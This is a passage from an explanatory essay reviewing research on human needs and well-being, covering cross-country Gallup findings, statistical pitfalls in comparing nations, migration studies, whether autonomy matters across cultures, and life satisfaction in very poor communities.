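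What a person wants at any moment depends on the situation as well as on this order. Someone having lunch with their boss will stop thinking about food and their career if a scorpion crawls up their leg, but probably not if an ant does. Experiments support the general idea. For example, people startle more strongly at loud noises in the dark, where they are more vulnerable.

The theory that people's priorities depend on the costs and benefits of each situation is more plausible than a fixed order of motives, and it accounts for some of Maslow's exceptions, such as artists who ignore hunger while they work. It is also harder to refute, because almost any order of priorities could fit it unless researchers specify in advance which situations should activate which motive.

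The revised pyramid is also a poor guide to what people need to live well, because evolution favours motives that help people reproduce, whether or not they make anyone happy. Kenrick and colleagues acknowledge that self-actualization may matter a great deal psychologically even if it has no separate evolutionary function. Likewise, parenting's place at the top does not show that people without children have an unmet need. To find out, researchers would have to check whether those people fare worse.

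## Does it matter whether other people's needs are met?

People rate their lives higher in countries where most others have enough food and shelter, even when their own needs are equally well met. Their daily feelings hardly differ. The 123-country study found both patterns, but it could not show that meeting other people's needs causes the higher ratings. Such countries also tend to have better hospitals and governments, which might explain the difference. Yes-or-no questions also capture little about a person's own living standard, so the national figure may partly reflect differences in living standards that those questions missed.

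### How much do countries differ?

In Tay and Diener's sample, differences between countries accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in life evaluation, 6 per cent in positive feelings and 4 per cent in negative feelings. Knowing where someone lives therefore helps much more in predicting how they rate their life than in predicting how they felt the day before.

Calvo, Zheng and colleagues (2012), in *Well-Being and Social Capital on Planet Earth*, found almost the same shares (24, 7 and 4 per cent) among 214,966 people in 142 countries. That is only weak confirmation, because both studies used the early years of the Gallup World Poll. They also reported averages by national income:

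| Country group | Ladder step (0 to 10) | Positive feelings (out of 2) | Negative feelings (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4.38 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Lower-middle income | 4.98 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Upper-middle income | 5.44 | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| High income | 6.46 | 1.46 | 0.87 |

The ladder score is two steps higher in the richest group of countries than in the poorest, but people in the poorest countries report the fewest negative feelings. Within each income group, Calvo and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in life evaluation. Much of the 24 per cent found across all income groups is therefore a difference between rich and poor countries.

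### Two people with the same needs met

Tay and Diener first entered each person's own needs into their model, then added the share of people in the country whose basic needs were met. This national share explained a further 10 per cent of the variance in life evaluation, compared with 13 per cent for a person's own six needs, but almost no further variance in feelings.

The share of people whose needs are met is the same for everyone in a country, so it can only explain differences between countries. It could have explained at most a further 24 per cent of the variation in life evaluation, and 6 and 4 per cent for the two measures of feelings. For feelings, it explained hardly any of that small amount.

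Two hypothetical teachers give Gallup identical answers about their needs. One lives in a country with an average share of people who have enough food and shelter, and the other in a country one standard deviation above that. The square root of 0.10 is about 0.32, so the second teacher should be roughly 0.32 standard deviations higher on the ladder. With a standard deviation of 2.4 steps, that is about three quarters of a step. Their answers about yesterday would probably be much the same.

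### Why is the worldwide correlation higher than in any region?

Basic needs correlated with life evaluation at 0.31 in the whole sample, but only at 0.15 to 0.27 in the eight world regions. The example below uses two invented regions of equal size to show how the overall correlation can be higher than every regional one. In both regions, people with enough food and shelter rate their lives one step higher than people without them, and everyone in the rich region rates their life one step higher than people in the same situation in the poor region.

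| | Basic needs met | Average step if met | Average step if unmet | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor region | 50% | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Rich region | 90% | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Both together | 70% | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.31 |

(The correlations assume that ladder scores have a standard deviation of 2 among people in the same region with the same need status.)

Most people without enough food live in the poor region, so in the combined sample they also have the disadvantage of living there. The gap of 1.5 steps includes some of that disadvantage. Hait (2026), in *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation*, restates the standard result behind this, which is that a pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients within and between groups. Here the coefficient within regions is 1. Between regions it is 3.5, because average scores differ by 1.4 steps and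 the shares with basic needs met differ by 0.4. About 81 per cent of the variance in need status lies within regions and 19 per cent between them, so

pooled gap = 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 3.5 ≈ 1.5 steps

The correlation is lower in the rich region, even though food matters just as much there, because nearly everyone has enough of it.

The worldwide correlation of 0.31 therefore overstates how much better off a person with enough food is than a neighbour without enough. It implied a gap of about 1.35 steps, but on the same assumptions, a more typical regional correlation of 0.2 implies a gap of about 0.9.

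### Livability theory

*Livability Theory* (Veenhoven, 2014) offers one reason why the country itself might matter. It assumes that humans, like other animals, have innate needs. Meeting these needs feels good, and people judge how much they like their lives by how they feel. Whether they can meet their needs depends on their abilities and their surroundings. Societies are systems for meeting needs, and some meet them better than others, so the theory predicts that people will be happier where institutions suit human needs.

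Veenhoven contrasts this with two rival views. In one, happiness depends only on comparing what people have with what they want, so improvements would never make anyone happier if wants kept growing. In the other, happiness is a fixed trait that living conditions don't affect. He argues that both views predict about the same average happiness in every country, but the averages he cites range from 2.8 out of 10 in Togo to 8.2 in Denmark. A country's average can also change, as Russia's did when it fell sharply after the rouble crisis of the late 1990s.

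This is good evidence that living conditions matter, but the theory fits Tay and Diener's results less well than it first appears to. If a society makes people happy by meeting their needs, the share of people in the country whose needs are met shouldn't help predict a person's happiness once we know which needs that person has met. It can help only if the society also meets needs that the survey left out, such as health. And if people judge their lives by how they feel, good conditions should go with better feelings as well as higher ladder scores. But Joshanloo, Jovanović and Taylor (2019), in *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level*, analysed 24 national indicators across 128 countries and found that average ladder scores group with education, health, safety and governance, while smiling and enjoyment belong to a separate group.

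### Public goods, security and concern for others

A well-fed teacher in a poor country may still have a bad road to work and no hospital nearby. She cannot buy a better road or a hospital on her own, and Gallup's questions about food, shelter and crime would not cover either. This explanation fits the ladder result well, and it also fits the weak result for feelings, because most people do not need a hospital on any particular day.

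Friends may be more useful in rich countries too. Calvo and colleagues found that having someone to count on was associated with a ladder score 0.40 standard deviations higher in high-income countries and 0.21 higher in low-income ones, after adjusting for income, education and other differences between people in the same country. This may be because a friend with savings can offer more help than one who is also short of food. If so, the value of a person's social support depends partly on whether other people's needs are met.

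Another possible reason, which Calvo and colleagues mention, is Maslow's hierarchy, in which friendship matters more once people have enough to eat. The tests of interactions described in the last section give this little support. It may also matter that only 11 per cent of people in high-income countries have nobody to count on, compared with 31 per cent in low-income ones. People with nobody to count on in a rich country may have other serious problems, such as poor health, which would make the link look stronger there.

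People might also rate their lives lower because they see hunger around them and fear it could happen to them. Gallup's questions about the past year would not measure that fear. But this fear should make people worry, and the national share barely predicted negative feelings, which included worry. *Living Among the Affluent*, a study of 838,151 people in 158 nations, even found more worry and anger in richer countries after controlling for personal income. Still, people may consider an uncertain future when they judge their lives, even if they don't feel worried on a typical day.

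Concern for others doesn't seem to explain much of the national effect either. Someone whose relatives are hungry should feel sad or angry about it at least some of the time. Calvo and colleagues cite research in which very poor South African families felt sadness, anger and frustration while caring for relatives with HIV/AIDS. But if such concern had a large effect nationally, people in countries with widespread hunger should report noticeably more sadness, and on the whole they don't.

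Envy would have the opposite effect, because other people's good fortune would lower a person's score. There is evidence that people compare themselves with their compatriots. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown found in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* that in 80 per cent of 109 countries, well-being was more closely associated with a person's income rank within the country than with the income itself. But rank cannot explain why Danes rate their lives higher than Togolese do, because the average person is in the middle of the ranking in both countries. If comparison lowers scores in countries where most people live well, the advantages of living there must be large enough to outweigh that effect.

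### Institutions that cause both

The national share may matter mainly because of other conditions that accompany it. A competent government can help people afford food and also run good schools and courts. If the schools and courts are what raise ladder scores, the share of people with enough food would predict the scores without affecting them.

Comparing countries makes it hard to identify which conditions matter, because countries differ in many related ways at once. Replication Index's *Subjective Well-being around the World*, a 2026 book chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, calls this the main limitation of such comparisons and illustrates it with World Values Survey data. Life satisfaction is 1.5 points lower in Arab countries than in English-speaking ones. Allowing for satisfaction with finances reduces the gap to 1.0, and allowing for perceived freedom as well reduces it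 to 0.85. None of the other predictors Schimmack tried reduced it further.

Joshanloo's indicators have the same problem. Education, health, safety and governance are so closely correlated that 128 countries are too few to separate their effects with any confidence.

### Could the national effect be a statistical illusion?

The two teachers may not have been equally well off. Both said they had enough money for food, but the one in the poorer country is more likely to have had only just enough. Her answer does not show this, but her country's average is some evidence of it, so the average could help predict her ladder score even if other people's needs had no effect on her.

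*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the general problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation of 0.49 disappears when the analysis controls for the recorded temperature. If it controls only for people's rough ratings of how hot they felt, a correlation of 0.33 remains, and ice cream sales still seem to predict drowning. A larger sample only makes this false result more likely to be statistically significant.

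Education researchers have found the same illusion in groups, where able classmates can appear to help pupils progress. Perry (2018) showed in *‘Phantom’ compositional effects in English school value-added measures* that ordinary error in earlier test scores can fully explain why pupils at England's selective grammar schools seem to make more progress than equally able pupils elsewhere.

We can estimate how large such a phantom effect would be here. Suppose that only a person's own material situation affects her ladder score, and that errors in individual answers cancel out in national averages. The national share would then appear to explain an extra

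r² × c / (1 − c) × ((1 − reliability) / reliability)²

of the variance, where r is the correlation between people's own basic needs and the ladder (0.31) and c is the share of the variance in basic needs that lies between countries. With an assumed c of 0.2, the results are:

| Reliability of the basic needs score | Apparent effect of the national share |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% |
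| 0.35 | 8.3% |

A reliability of 0.65 would be normal for so few questions, and it produces a spurious effect much smaller than the 10 per cent that Tay and Diener found. But scoring needs as met or unmet loses more information. If living standards follow a bell curve and three quarters of people count as having their needs met, the split alone multiplies reliability by about 0.54, lowering it from 0.65 to about 0.35. The spurious effect could then be nearly as large as the one Tay and Diener found.

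The illusion would also explain why the national share adds so little to predictions of feelings. The size of the illusion depends on r², and basic needs are less closely linked to feelings than to the ladder. This explanation is probably the strongest challenge to the idea that other people's needs matter in themselves. Researchers could test it by measuring each person's food, housing and possessions in detail and checking whether the national effect shrinks.

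### What happens to people who move?

Migrants offer a different kind of evidence, because the same person lives under two sets of national conditions. *Migration as a Test of the Happiness Set Point Hypothesis* (Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett, 2016) compared the life satisfaction of immigrants to Canada with that of people in up to 100 countries of origin. Immigrants' average satisfaction was close to that of other Canadians wherever they came from. If temperament or upbringing fixed satisfaction, it would have been close to the average in their countries of origin. In the first comparison, which covered 56 countries, immigrants scored more than a point higher on average than people in their countries of origin, and the gains were largest for those from the least satisfied countries.

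The researchers found little sign that happier people are more likely to emigrate. People who told Gallup that they wanted to move to Canada were no more satisfied than those who wanted to stay, and in some regions they were less satisfied. Immigrants' average satisfaction also stayed flat over the first 20 years after arrival, whereas it would have gradually risen if the dissatisfied had been going home.

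Gains are not always so large. Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* compared migrants with similar people who wanted to leave but had not, and put the average gain at 9 per cent, with no gain on some routes. The country of origin also seems to have some lasting effect. Replication Index reports a correlation of about 0.3 between the ranking of countries of origin and the ranking of immigrant groups in Canada.

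Migration is strong evidence against the view that temperament or national character explains most of the difference between countries. It is weaker evidence that other people's needs matter, because someone who moves from Zimbabwe to Canada usually gets a higher income as well as better-fed neighbours. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change other people's circumstances without changing the person's own. Experiments have done this with smaller groups by changing who a person's peers are, and Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, concludes that they have found few socially important effects. But these experiments change people's classmates or colleagues, not their hospitals or courts, so they cannot rule out a benefit from living in a country that works well.

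## Do the same needs matter equally in every culture?

The same needs seem to matter in nearly every culture, but not equally. In most countries surveyed, people who have met a need report higher well-being than people who haven't, but the size of the difference varies, sometimes a great deal. Psychologists disagree most about autonomy, which some regard as a Western value and others as a need everyone has. They disagree partly because they use both "universal" and "autonomy" in more than one sense.

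### Three senses of "universal"

A psychologist who calls a need universal may be making any of these claims:

- In every country, people who have met the need are better off on average than people who haven't.
- The benefit is equally large in every country.
- The need benefits every group within a country or, in the strictest version, every single person.

Suppose respect goes with a full extra step on the ladder in one country and a fifth of a step in another. The first claim is then true of both countries, but the second is false. The third may also be false, because some people in either country may gain nothing from respect, and a national average would not show this.

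A few hundred people per country are usually enough to show whether a strong link is positive or negative, but comparing its size between countries takes far more. Even supporters of self-determination theory are still researching whether its three needs matter equally in every culture. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) include universality versus variability among the themes of their review of two decades of work on those needs.

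### Eight world regions

The correlations had the expected sign in all eight of Tay and Diener's world regions. This supports the first claim at the regional level, though individual countries within a region could still be exceptions.

The strength of the correlations varied a lot by region. In Southeast Asia, respect, autonomy and social support had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 with life evaluation, while autonomy reached about 0.20 in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. On the assumptions used earlier, a correlation of 0.03 means a gap of about an eighth of a step, and a correlation of 0.20 means a gap of almost nine tenths of a step.

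A correlation shrinks when nearly everybody meets a need, but that can't explain the correlation of only 0.03 in Southeast Asia. A gap of nine tenths of a step would produce a correlation that low only if about 99.5 per cent of people there met the need.

Pooling several countries is a more plausible explanation. In the 123-country study, respect was slightly less common in countries where people met more of their needs overall. The example below uses two invented countries of equal size to show how this can affect a regional figure.

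| | Share respected | Average step if respected | Average step if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 90% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Richer country | 75% | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Both together | 82.5% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In each country, respected people stand half a step higher than others, but the gap disappears when the two countries are combined because more of the respected people live in the poorer one. Something similar may have happened in Southeast Asia, where incomes differ greatly between countries.

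The shares of explained variance differ even more than the correlations. Basic needs account for 88 per cent of what the six needs explain about life evaluation in Southeast Asia, but only 23 per cent in the Middle East. The high share in Southeast Asia may only reflect how little the other needs explain there, so it doesn't show that food matters four times as much as in the Middle East. For example, food and shelter could explain 3 per cent of all the variance in both regions. Their share would be 88 per cent if all six needs explained 3.4 per cent in Southeast Asia, and 23 per cent if all six explained 13 per cent in the Middle East.

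These figures also cover only life evaluation. Worldwide, respect and social support are linked more closely to daily feelings than to life evaluation, so the weak correlations here don't show that Southeast Asians can do without them.

### Is autonomy a Western value?

The results for autonomy in East and South Asia are surprising because many cultural psychologists would predict the opposite. In their view, middle-class Americans and Europeans benefit from acting independently because they learn to value it, while people in East Asia learn to fit in with others and so benefit from harmonious relationships.

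Supporters of self-determination theory reply that this objection is about independence, while they define autonomy as acting willingly. Its opposite is coercion, and people can act willingly or under pressure whether they decide alone or follow somebody else. For example, four students might choose a university course in these ways:

| | Willingly | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | She picks the course that interests her | She has to choose by herself because her parents refuse to help |
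| Follows her parents | She takes their advice because she trusts them | She takes the course they insist on |

According to the theory, both students in the "willingly" column are autonomous. Studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece found that who makes a decision can be separated from how willingly the adolescent goes along with it. Willingness had the stronger and more consistent link with well-being.

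The theory also allows societies to differ in how much they emphasize a need, how many chances they offer to meet it, and how people meet it. For example, someone in a collectivist society, where people put the group's goals first, may feel autonomous when following a respected relative's advice, while an individualist may feel autonomous only when voicing her own opinion.

The distinction between autonomy and independence is a good answer to the claim that autonomy means leaving home and ignoring one's parents. But it also limits what supporters can count as evidence. If independence isn't autonomy, a finding that people in individualist countries are happier doesn't show that everyone needs autonomy.

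Gallup's questions fall somewhere between the two definitions. A woman who willingly spent yesterday looking after her grandchildren may say that she didn't choose how to spend her time. The questions are closer to the supposedly Western idea of personal choice than self-determination theory's definition is. Yet the answers predicted life evaluation in East and South Asia, which counts against the objection.

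### Students in four countries

In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) measured autonomy as willingness and compared its link with well-being between countries. Deci and Ryan, who founded the theory, were co-authors.

A study of 324 adolescents in China and 359 in Belgium found that autonomy and competence each predicted higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms. Relatedness did not improve the prediction once the other two were in the model. These links did not differ significantly between the countries, but the autonomy questions had poor reliability in China (0.47, compared with 0.69 in Belgium).

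For the second study, the researchers wrote a better questionnaire and gave it to 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. They started with 42 statements and kept 24. The statements they dropped included two about autonomy that fitted badly with the rest in China, one of which was "I feel free to do things my own way". The researchers suggest that such phrases may refer to independence in Chinese.

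The researchers removed these statements because of how they related to the other statements about needs, before looking at well-being. A critic could object that removing them makes Chinese students look more like everyone else, but the remaining statements could still have predicted well-being in Belgium and not in China.

The questionnaire also measures need frustration, which means something actively blocks a need, as when a group excludes someone. The table gives the coefficient for each need, in standard deviations, with the other two needs held constant.

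| | Autonomy | Relatedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and life satisfaction | 0.42 | 0.23 | not significant |
| Satisfaction and vitality (feeling alive and energetic) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Frustration and depressive symptoms | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

These links remained after the researchers allowed for family income and for satisfaction with money and health. Again, letting the links differ between countries did not improve the model significantly.

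This is good evidence that autonomy goes with well-being among Chinese and Peruvian students as well as American ones, but much weaker evidence that the links are equally strong. The researchers used half of the sample to build the questionnaire and the other half to test their hypotheses, which left about 130 students per country. If the true correlation were 0.5 in one country and 0.3 in another, a comparison of two samples that small would miss the difference about half the time. One of the tests for differences was also close to significant. The statistic for the model that combined the three needs was 27.7, and the threshold for significance was 28.9.

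University students in Beijing and Lima may also have more in common with students in Flanders than with poor farmers in their own countries. Chen and colleagues recommend testing less educated and poorer people. The study described earlier, of deprived adults in China and young South Africans, did some of this testing and also found that all three needs mattered.

### Twenty-seven European countries

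*Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022) used European Social Survey answers from 48,550 people in 27 countries, collected in 2012 and 2013. A sample this large can reveal differences that a small study would miss. The researchers combined answers to nine questions into a single score covering autonomy, competence and relatedness.

People with higher scores were happier, more satisfied with life and more likely to find what they did worthwhile, and they had fewer symptoms of depression. This was true in all 27 countries, even after the researchers allowed for income, perceived place in society, age, gender and religiousness. When they tested each need separately, it also had the expected link with all four outcomes in every country.

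But a model that let the links vary between countries fitted the data far better than one that kept them equal. That test covered all the predictors at once, so part of the difference in fit may come from predictors other than needs, such as religion, which could matter more in some countries. When the researchers tested each need separately, the model with varying links still fitted better every time. They describe the differences between countries as relatively small and found no country that stood out.

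The European result is more consistent with the result for students in four countries than it seems. If the links differ a little from country to country, a study of nearly 50,000 people will probably find a significant difference, while a study of 526 students probably won't.

The direction of the European links is more certain than their size. The two questions about autonomy had a reliability of only 0.36. The model's coefficient for the combined score and happiness was 0.86, but the plain correlation was 0.53, and the usual correction for unreliable measures raises that only to about 0.72. The statistical method probably explains some of the remaining gap. Martela and colleagues also could not get a model to work when it let the effects of all three needs vary by country, so we can't tell from the study whether autonomy matters more in some parts of Europe. European countries vary in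 wealth and individualism, but none is as poor as Tanzania or Nepal.

### Does the questionnaire work everywhere?

Comparing countries makes sense only if people understand the questions the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that Tay and Diener did not check this, so some of the regional differences they found may come from translation.

Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the 24-statement questionnaire with 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. Its six parts (satisfaction and frustration of each need) appeared in every country, and across genders and sexual orientations. The researchers call the equivalence between groups "partial-to-strong", meaning that some statements did not work quite the same way for all groups.

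A weaker form of equivalence, in which each statement tracks the need equally closely in every country, is enough for comparing how strongly needs go with well-being. Comparing average scores requires a stronger form, in which people who have met a need to the same degree also give the same answers. Without it, the difference between the average autonomy scores in the student study, 4.24 in Peru and 3.42 in China, could simply reflect a Peruvian habit of choosing higher numbers.

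This test of the questionnaire removes one objection to research on universal needs, but it doesn't show that the needs matter equally. A thermometer can work equally well in Oslo and Delhi even if hot weather harms people more in one city than in the other. The respondents may also not be typical of their countries, because they were people who took part in the International Sex Survey.

### Do wealth and values change what matters?

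Oishi and colleagues looked for differences between countries instead of similarities. They thought people judge their lives mainly by what they lack and by what their culture values. Besides the result about money described earlier, their study of 54,446 adults found that satisfaction with home life predicted life satisfaction more strongly in richer nations. Job satisfaction predicted it about equally well everywhere.

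In their second study, which is more relevant to autonomy, 6,782 students in 39 nations rated how satisfied they were with themselves and with their freedom. Both ratings predicted life satisfaction better in individualist nations and in wealthier ones. The figures below show how many points life satisfaction, scored from 5 to 35, rose with each extra point on either seven-point rating.

| Country | Individualism (1 to 10) | Freedom | Self |
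|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.55 | 1.31 | 3.02 |
| Finland | 7.15 | 3.30 | 2.72 |
| Egypt | 4.40 | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| Japan | 4.30 | 1.80 | 2.63 |
| Tanzania | 3.00 | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| China | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

China and Finland fit the theory, but other countries don't. The United States was the most individualist nation in the study, yet its figure for freedom was almost exactly the average for all 39 countries and lower than Japan's or Egypt's. Some of this variation is chance, since many of the national samples had only about 100 students. The negative figures for Tanzania, for example, are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

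The overall trend for freedom is also weak. Individualism predicted a stronger link, but only by a lenient test that counted differences in the expected direction. The result became marginal once the researchers allowed for family income. The trend for satisfaction with oneself is stronger, though national wealth predicted it better than individualism did.

Oishi and colleagues saw their results as a challenge to self-determination theory. In many cultures, reaching a goal also means meeting the family's expectations. They argued that the theory classes meeting these expectations as external motivation and so wrongly predicts that it won't make people happy. The definition of autonomy as willingness answers much of this objection, because a daughter who shares her family's goals can pursue them willingly. But that definition doesn't explain why satisfaction with oneself predicts life satisfaction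 so much better in some countries than in others.

### Money and individualism in 63 societies

Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, compared 63 societies by combining published studies of 420,599 people who had answered one of three questionnaires about distress, anxiety or burnout at work. They avoided questions about happiness because these may favour Western ideas of a good life. In one study they cite, 98 per cent of Americans' descriptions of happiness were positive, compared with 67 per cent of Japanese ones.

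More individualist countries had better average scores, and national wealth generally explained little more once individualism was taken into account. People reported an average of 17 per cent of the possible symptoms on the distress questionnaire, and this figure was about 3 percentage points lower for each extra unit of individualism (roughly one standard deviation).

Distress rose with individualism among the more collectivist societies, but among the more individualist European societies it fell as individualism increased, then levelled off at the top of the scale. Becoming slightly more individualist would therefore not necessarily reduce distress in a moderately collectivist country.

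Victoria University of Wellington's *Money, Autonomy & Happiness* presents the finding by the university's own researchers as evidence that giving people autonomy does more for their well-being than giving them money. But for this analysis, the researchers estimated how much autonomy people have by giving each country a score for individualism, based on national ratings of values, rather than by asking participants about their autonomy. Individualism isn't autonomy as self-determination theory defines it. The study also measured forms of distress rather than happiness or life evaluation, so it can't show that money adds nothing to either.

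The distress questionnaire may also miss symptoms in people who have been miserable for years. Respondents report whether they feel worse than usual, and the scoring counts "same as usual" as healthy. This could be one reason that Nigerians reported fewer symptoms than Americans (11 per cent against 20).

### Do the two bodies of work conflict?

The two sides mostly agree that satisfying these needs is linked to greater well-being. In 37 of the 39 nations that Oishi and colleagues studied, people who were more satisfied with their freedom tended to be more satisfied with their lives. The link was negative in the other two nations, but not statistically significant in either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy benefits only people whose culture values it.

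The studies conflict over whether the links are equally strong, but the evidence suggests that they vary. The study that found no differences was small, while the European study found some even within one fairly prosperous continent. It is harder to say how much the links vary worldwide, because the studies with the widest range of countries used the crudest measures.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how studies measure well-being. When people judge their lives, they may give extra weight to what their culture values, even if other things affect them just as much. A Chinese student might hardly think about freedom when rating her life and still feel more energetic on days when nobody pressures her. Culture would then affect how people judge their lives more than it affects what is good for them. To check this, researchers would need to compare judgements and feelings across the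 same broad range of countries, using the same measure of autonomy.

### Does everyone benefit?

The strictest kind of universality concerns individuals rather than cultures, and researchers have tested it much less. Chen and colleagues tested whether needs matter less for the well-being of people who don't care about them. In their first study, students rated how important each need was to them, and in the second, how much they wanted more of it. Neither rating made a significant difference to how strongly satisfying the needs was associated with well-being.

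Both tests have a weakness. Students in the first study rated the importance of autonomy at an average of 4.5 out of 5 in Belgium and 4.4 in China, so few of them can have been indifferent to it. Their desire for more autonomy varied more, but students who already had plenty tended to score lower, so a low score could mean contentment as easily as indifference.

Better evidence comes from people with an avoidant attachment style, who regard close relationships as unimportant. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that these people still benefit from relatedness. They also cite studies that used pictures to measure people's motives indirectly. People with a weak drive for achievement or closeness still benefited from competence or relatedness in particular activities, such as a sports course, but less than others did.

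Comparing groups cannot rule out individual exceptions. If the benefit of autonomy followed a bell curve with an average of 0.3 steps on the ladder and a standard deviation of 0.2, about one person in fifteen would gain nothing from autonomy or be worse off with it. A large enough sample from any country would still show a clear positive link. Diary studies come closer to testing the claim because they follow the same people over time. They show that well-being rises and falls with need satisfaction from day to day, but they usually report the pattern for the average participant.

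## How can some very poor communities report good lives?

Some communities with very little money rate their lives about as highly as people in rich countries do. The most likely reason is that many of them still have enough food, shelter and company, which they get from their own land, animals and relatives. Poor people who have to buy everything, as in the slums of Calcutta, report worse lives, and among them, those with the least money tend to report the worst. But researchers have not checked whether people in the most satisfied communities have their needs met, so modest aspirations or being long used to hardship could also explain part of the result.

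### The poor of Calcutta

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 people in Calcutta whose families lived on an average of about $60 a month. People rated five statements about their lives by pointing to one of seven faces, from an extreme frown to an extreme smile. Some couldn't use the seven-point scale, so the researchers reduced all the answers to a scale from 1 (negative) to 3 (positive), with 2 as neutral.

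| | Slum dwellers | Sex workers | Pavement dwellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 31 | 32 | 20 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 3) | 2.23 | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with family (1 to 3) | 2.73 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Income, as rated by the researchers (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.28 | 2.53 |
| Housing, as rated by the researchers (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.68 | 1.57 |

The average for all three groups was 1.93, just below neutral, while 29 students at a Calcutta university averaged 2.43. Slum dwellers did not differ significantly from the students, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

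People were more satisfied with the parts of their lives than with the whole. On average they gave positive ratings to all twelve parts the interviewers asked about, including food (2.56) and even income (2.12). Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that a child's death can make someone less satisfied with their life as a whole without changing how they feel about their meals.

Income had a correlation of 0.45 with life satisfaction, as strong as in Gallup's first worldwide survey, even though the study's income categories ran only from under $23 a month to over $93. The calculation included 64 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Still, the result suggests that small differences in income matter a good deal to people with almost no money.

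### Maasai, Amish and Inughuit

*Culture and Well-Being* (Diener, 2009) reprints a 2005 study by Diener, Biswas-Diener and Joar Vittersø of three communities far from ordinary consumer life. The Maasai in the study herd animals in Kenya, have no electricity or running water, and live largely outside the cash economy. The Amish are conservative Christians in Illinois who shun cars and much other modern technology. The Inughuit live in the far north of Greenland, where many still hunt, although they have television and some have modern jobs. Participants rated the same five statements as in Calcutta on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

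| | Maasai | Amish | Inughuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 127 | 52 | 179 |
| Life satisfaction | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Share above neutral | 98% | 61% | 83% |
| Satisfaction with family | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Satisfaction with food | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with income | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

People might have exaggerated their happiness to a visitor, so the researchers also used other measures. Friends and relatives of Maasai and Inughuit participants said how often the participants felt various emotions. Maasai and Amish participants had one minute to list good memories and another to list bad ones. The researchers also approached 22 Inughuit at random moments and asked how they felt just then. Good feelings and memories outnumbered bad ones on every measure, so people were probably not just pretending to be happy.

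The exact scores are less trustworthy. Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?*, a blog post, points out that another paper co-written by Diener gives the Amish of Pennsylvania 5.8, as high as the richest Americans, and has very different figures for the Maasai and Inughuit. The Amish also value humility, which may lower their ratings of their own lives. They rated every part of life higher than life as a whole, except their satisfaction with themselves (4.2).

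### Nineteen communities with little cash

The largest study of this kind is Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*. They asked 2,966 people at 19 rural sites to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Most sites had an estimated monetary income below $1,000 per person a year, yet the average rating was 6.8. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with a GDP below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 on the ladder.

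Part of that gap comes from the surveys asking different questions. Galbraith and colleagues asked about satisfaction, and satisfaction scores in the latest World Values Survey average a point higher than Gallup's ladder scores for the same countries. Subtracting a point leaves 5.8, only slightly above the highest score among the poor countries. Earlier comparisons found that answers to the two questions differ most at low incomes, so even 5.8 may be too high. But four sites averaged between 8.1 and 8.6, and would still score above 7 even with a point subtracted. In the 2022 report, only countries with a GDP above $40,000 per person reached 7.

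The published site averages also follow a clear regional pattern:

| Region | Sites | Purchased goods per person (median site) | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 6 | $580 | 7.9 |
| Asia, Fiji and Algeria | 7 | $431 | 7.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | $34 | 5.4 |

All five sites that averaged 8 or more are in Latin America, where people in national surveys also report better lives than their incomes would predict. None of the six sites in sub-Saharan Africa reached 6. So even among communities with little money, the poorest were mostly the least satisfied. But Tuareg in Algeria owned about $24 worth of goods each and averaged 6.9, while Mongolians in China's Ordos Desert owned the most ($4,376) and averaged 5.3.

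Wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the variance in life satisfaction among individuals. Wealth and village of residence together explained 35 per cent. Villages evidently differ in something that matters much more than purchased goods, but the study doesn't show what it is.

### Little cash is not the same as unmet needs

Galbraith and colleagues estimated income at each site from ten kinds of purchased goods, such as motorbikes, mobile phones and cooking pots. They left out livestock and homemade canoes because people in these communities rarely buy them, so a family with forty goats and no phone would look very poor by this measure.

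In an earlier survey of 33 similar tropical communities, wages and business brought in the equivalent of $593 a year per adult. Crops, livestock and forest products raised the total to $2,174, so a measure that left them out would have missed nearly three-quarters of what people lived on.

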